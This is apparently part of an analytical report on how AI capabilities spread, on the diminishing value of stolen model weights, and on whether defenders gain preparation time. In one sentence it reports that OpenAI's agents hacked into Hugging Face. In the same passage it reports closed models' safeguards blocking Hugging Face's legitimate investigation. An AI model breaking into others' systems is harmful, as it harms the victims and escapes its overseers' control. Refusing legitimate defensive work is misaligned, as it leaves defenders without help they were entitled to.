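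Epoch estimates that such a card, an RTX 5090 with 32 GB, can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the parameters take up about 22 GB, and Epoch allows 7 GB for a KV cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for other needs. It estimates that a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens would need about 16 GB for the cache, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters. Epoch also cautions that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The wide gap on DeepSWE between K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on such a card, also suggests a longer lag.

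Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, is less optimistic about small models and expects one RTX 5090 to run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models on AISI's short tasks, so matching a closed model on a gaming card would take about 22 months in total, nearly twice Epoch's upper figure. Osman's own experience may explain the 18-month estimate. In the transcript of his AI Engineer talk, he says that a 27-billion-parameter model on his gaming card now beats Llama 3 405B, which came out about a year and a half earlier.

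### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of how abilities spread while the leading developers keep their lead. They assume that a model's performance depends on how much money its developer spends on computing:

performance = f(money spent on training)

Training an AI model to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, because chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect).

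Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year, faster than the fourfold decline that Ord uses. Even if the price of computation stayed constant, a developer that spent $100 million two years from now would get a model that would cost $3.6 billion to train today. The leaders lose this advantage only where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, because spending more there brings no useful improvement.

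In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. They later drop that assumption and mention competitors, states and terrorist groups that might steal an AI model. But a stolen model does not improve while the developer builds better ones, so the recipient would have to steal again or train the model further to keep up.

The cost of using a model of a given ability falls as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025), the most systematic source on this, finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI found declines of tenfold or more between April 2023 and March 2025, at different speeds for different tasks. AISI's tests contain an extreme case. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28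 cents. These are the developers' advertised prices, so the difference may partly reflect their profit margins.

A recipient of stolen weights gets only some of these savings. Cheaper chips and faster engines reduce the cost of running any model, but much of the decline comes from new models that do the same work with less computation, and the stolen model still has the same number of parameters. If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, lawful providers will charge 33 to 44 percent less for it by the end of a three-month setup. A recipient who hopes to sell answers would therefore face cheaper competition before serving the first customer.

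Growth in model size has the opposite effect, and the newest models may get more expensive to run even as the performance of last year's best models quickly gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* also finds that much of the recent progress has required more expensive models. Moonshot's largest model nearly tripled in size in the first seven months of 2026, so somebody who bought a machine just big enough for Kimi K2.6 has to buy a larger one for K3 or wait for a smaller model of the same ability.

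### Two thefts

The table follows two stolen models over 18 months, in points on Epoch's index. One was the best model on sale at the time of the theft, and the other was an unreleased model a year ahead of it. The table assumes that the best model on sale gains 14 points a year and that the best open-weight model stays 8 points behind it.

| Months after the theft | Released model's lead over open-weight models | Unreleased model's lead over models on sale | Unreleased model's lead over open-weight models |
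|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 18.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| 9 | −2.5 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| 12 | −6 | 0 | 8 |
| 18 | −13 | −7 | 1 |

Real progress comes in jumps, so the actual dates could be months earlier or later.

Suppose a thief copies a released model on the day it goes on sale, and the recipient already has a suitable server but needs three months to get the model working. If open-weight models catch up four to seven months after the release, the recipient has an advantage for one to four months. If the theft happens three months after the release, the advantage lasts at most one month, and the recipient may not get the model working until two months after open-weight models have caught up.

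An early delay loses a disproportionate share of the model's value, because its lead is largest at the beginning. In the table, the released model stays ahead for just under seven months. A three-month setup uses up 44 percent of that time, but 68 percent of the total lead, which is the sum of the model's monthly leads in points.

For the unreleased model, a three-month setup matters much less. The recipient starts with a lead of 10.5 points over anything on sale, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. After setup, the advantage lasts another nine months over people who can buy the best model, and 13 to 16 months over those who use open-weight models. Setup uses up only 29 percent of the total lead over open-weight models. The assumed one-year lead over models on sale is generous, and the advantage would be a month shorter for each month less of lead. The developer could also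 shorten the advantage by releasing the model early.

A setup time of four to seven months would wipe out the released model's advantage, but the unreleased model would keep some of its advantage for 16 to 19 months. A good team might need several months to port undocumented weights, so an unknown architecture could make a released model worthless to it, but probably not an unreleased one. Banerjee's doubts about the resale value of stolen weights also apply much more strongly to released models.

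### When a few months are enough

These calculations measure the model's value by its lead over other models. That suits a company competing with the developer or a state racing to build better AI, but not somebody who wants to do damage. A model that can break into a hospital's network can still do so after a better model appears, unless the hospital has improved its defences. Even a one-month lead is enough time to get the few answers such a person may need. The harm can also last much longer than the lead. A group that learned to make a pathogen would keep that knowledge, and hidden access to a network might go unnoticed for years.

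The usual reply is that defenders can use the delay too. AISI calls the period when open-weight models lag behind closed ones a "preparation time", in which defenders with the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without safeguards. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that, after a dangerous capability is discovered and before it spreads to malicious users, a leading developer could use its model to find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

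How much of a head start defenders get after a theft depends on whether the model has been released. If it is already on sale, defenders can start using it on the day of the theft, three months before the recipient in the example. If it is unreleased, the recipient starts in month three, and most defenders don't get an equally capable model until month twelve. The developer could prevent this nine-month lag by giving defenders early access, but it has less reason to hurry if it hasn't noticed the theft.

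A head start with a closed model is less useful to defenders if its safeguards block their work. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that open weights strengthen defence, CBS News reports. Amodei replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely. At least one incident supports the companies' argument. When OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, the safeguards of leading closed models blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation as if it were an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead.

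The reply is weakest in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. They suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders, which work even when the attacker knows how to make the agent. But three months is very little time to pass a law or get every DNA supplier to screen its orders, so most of these measures would have to be in place before the theft.
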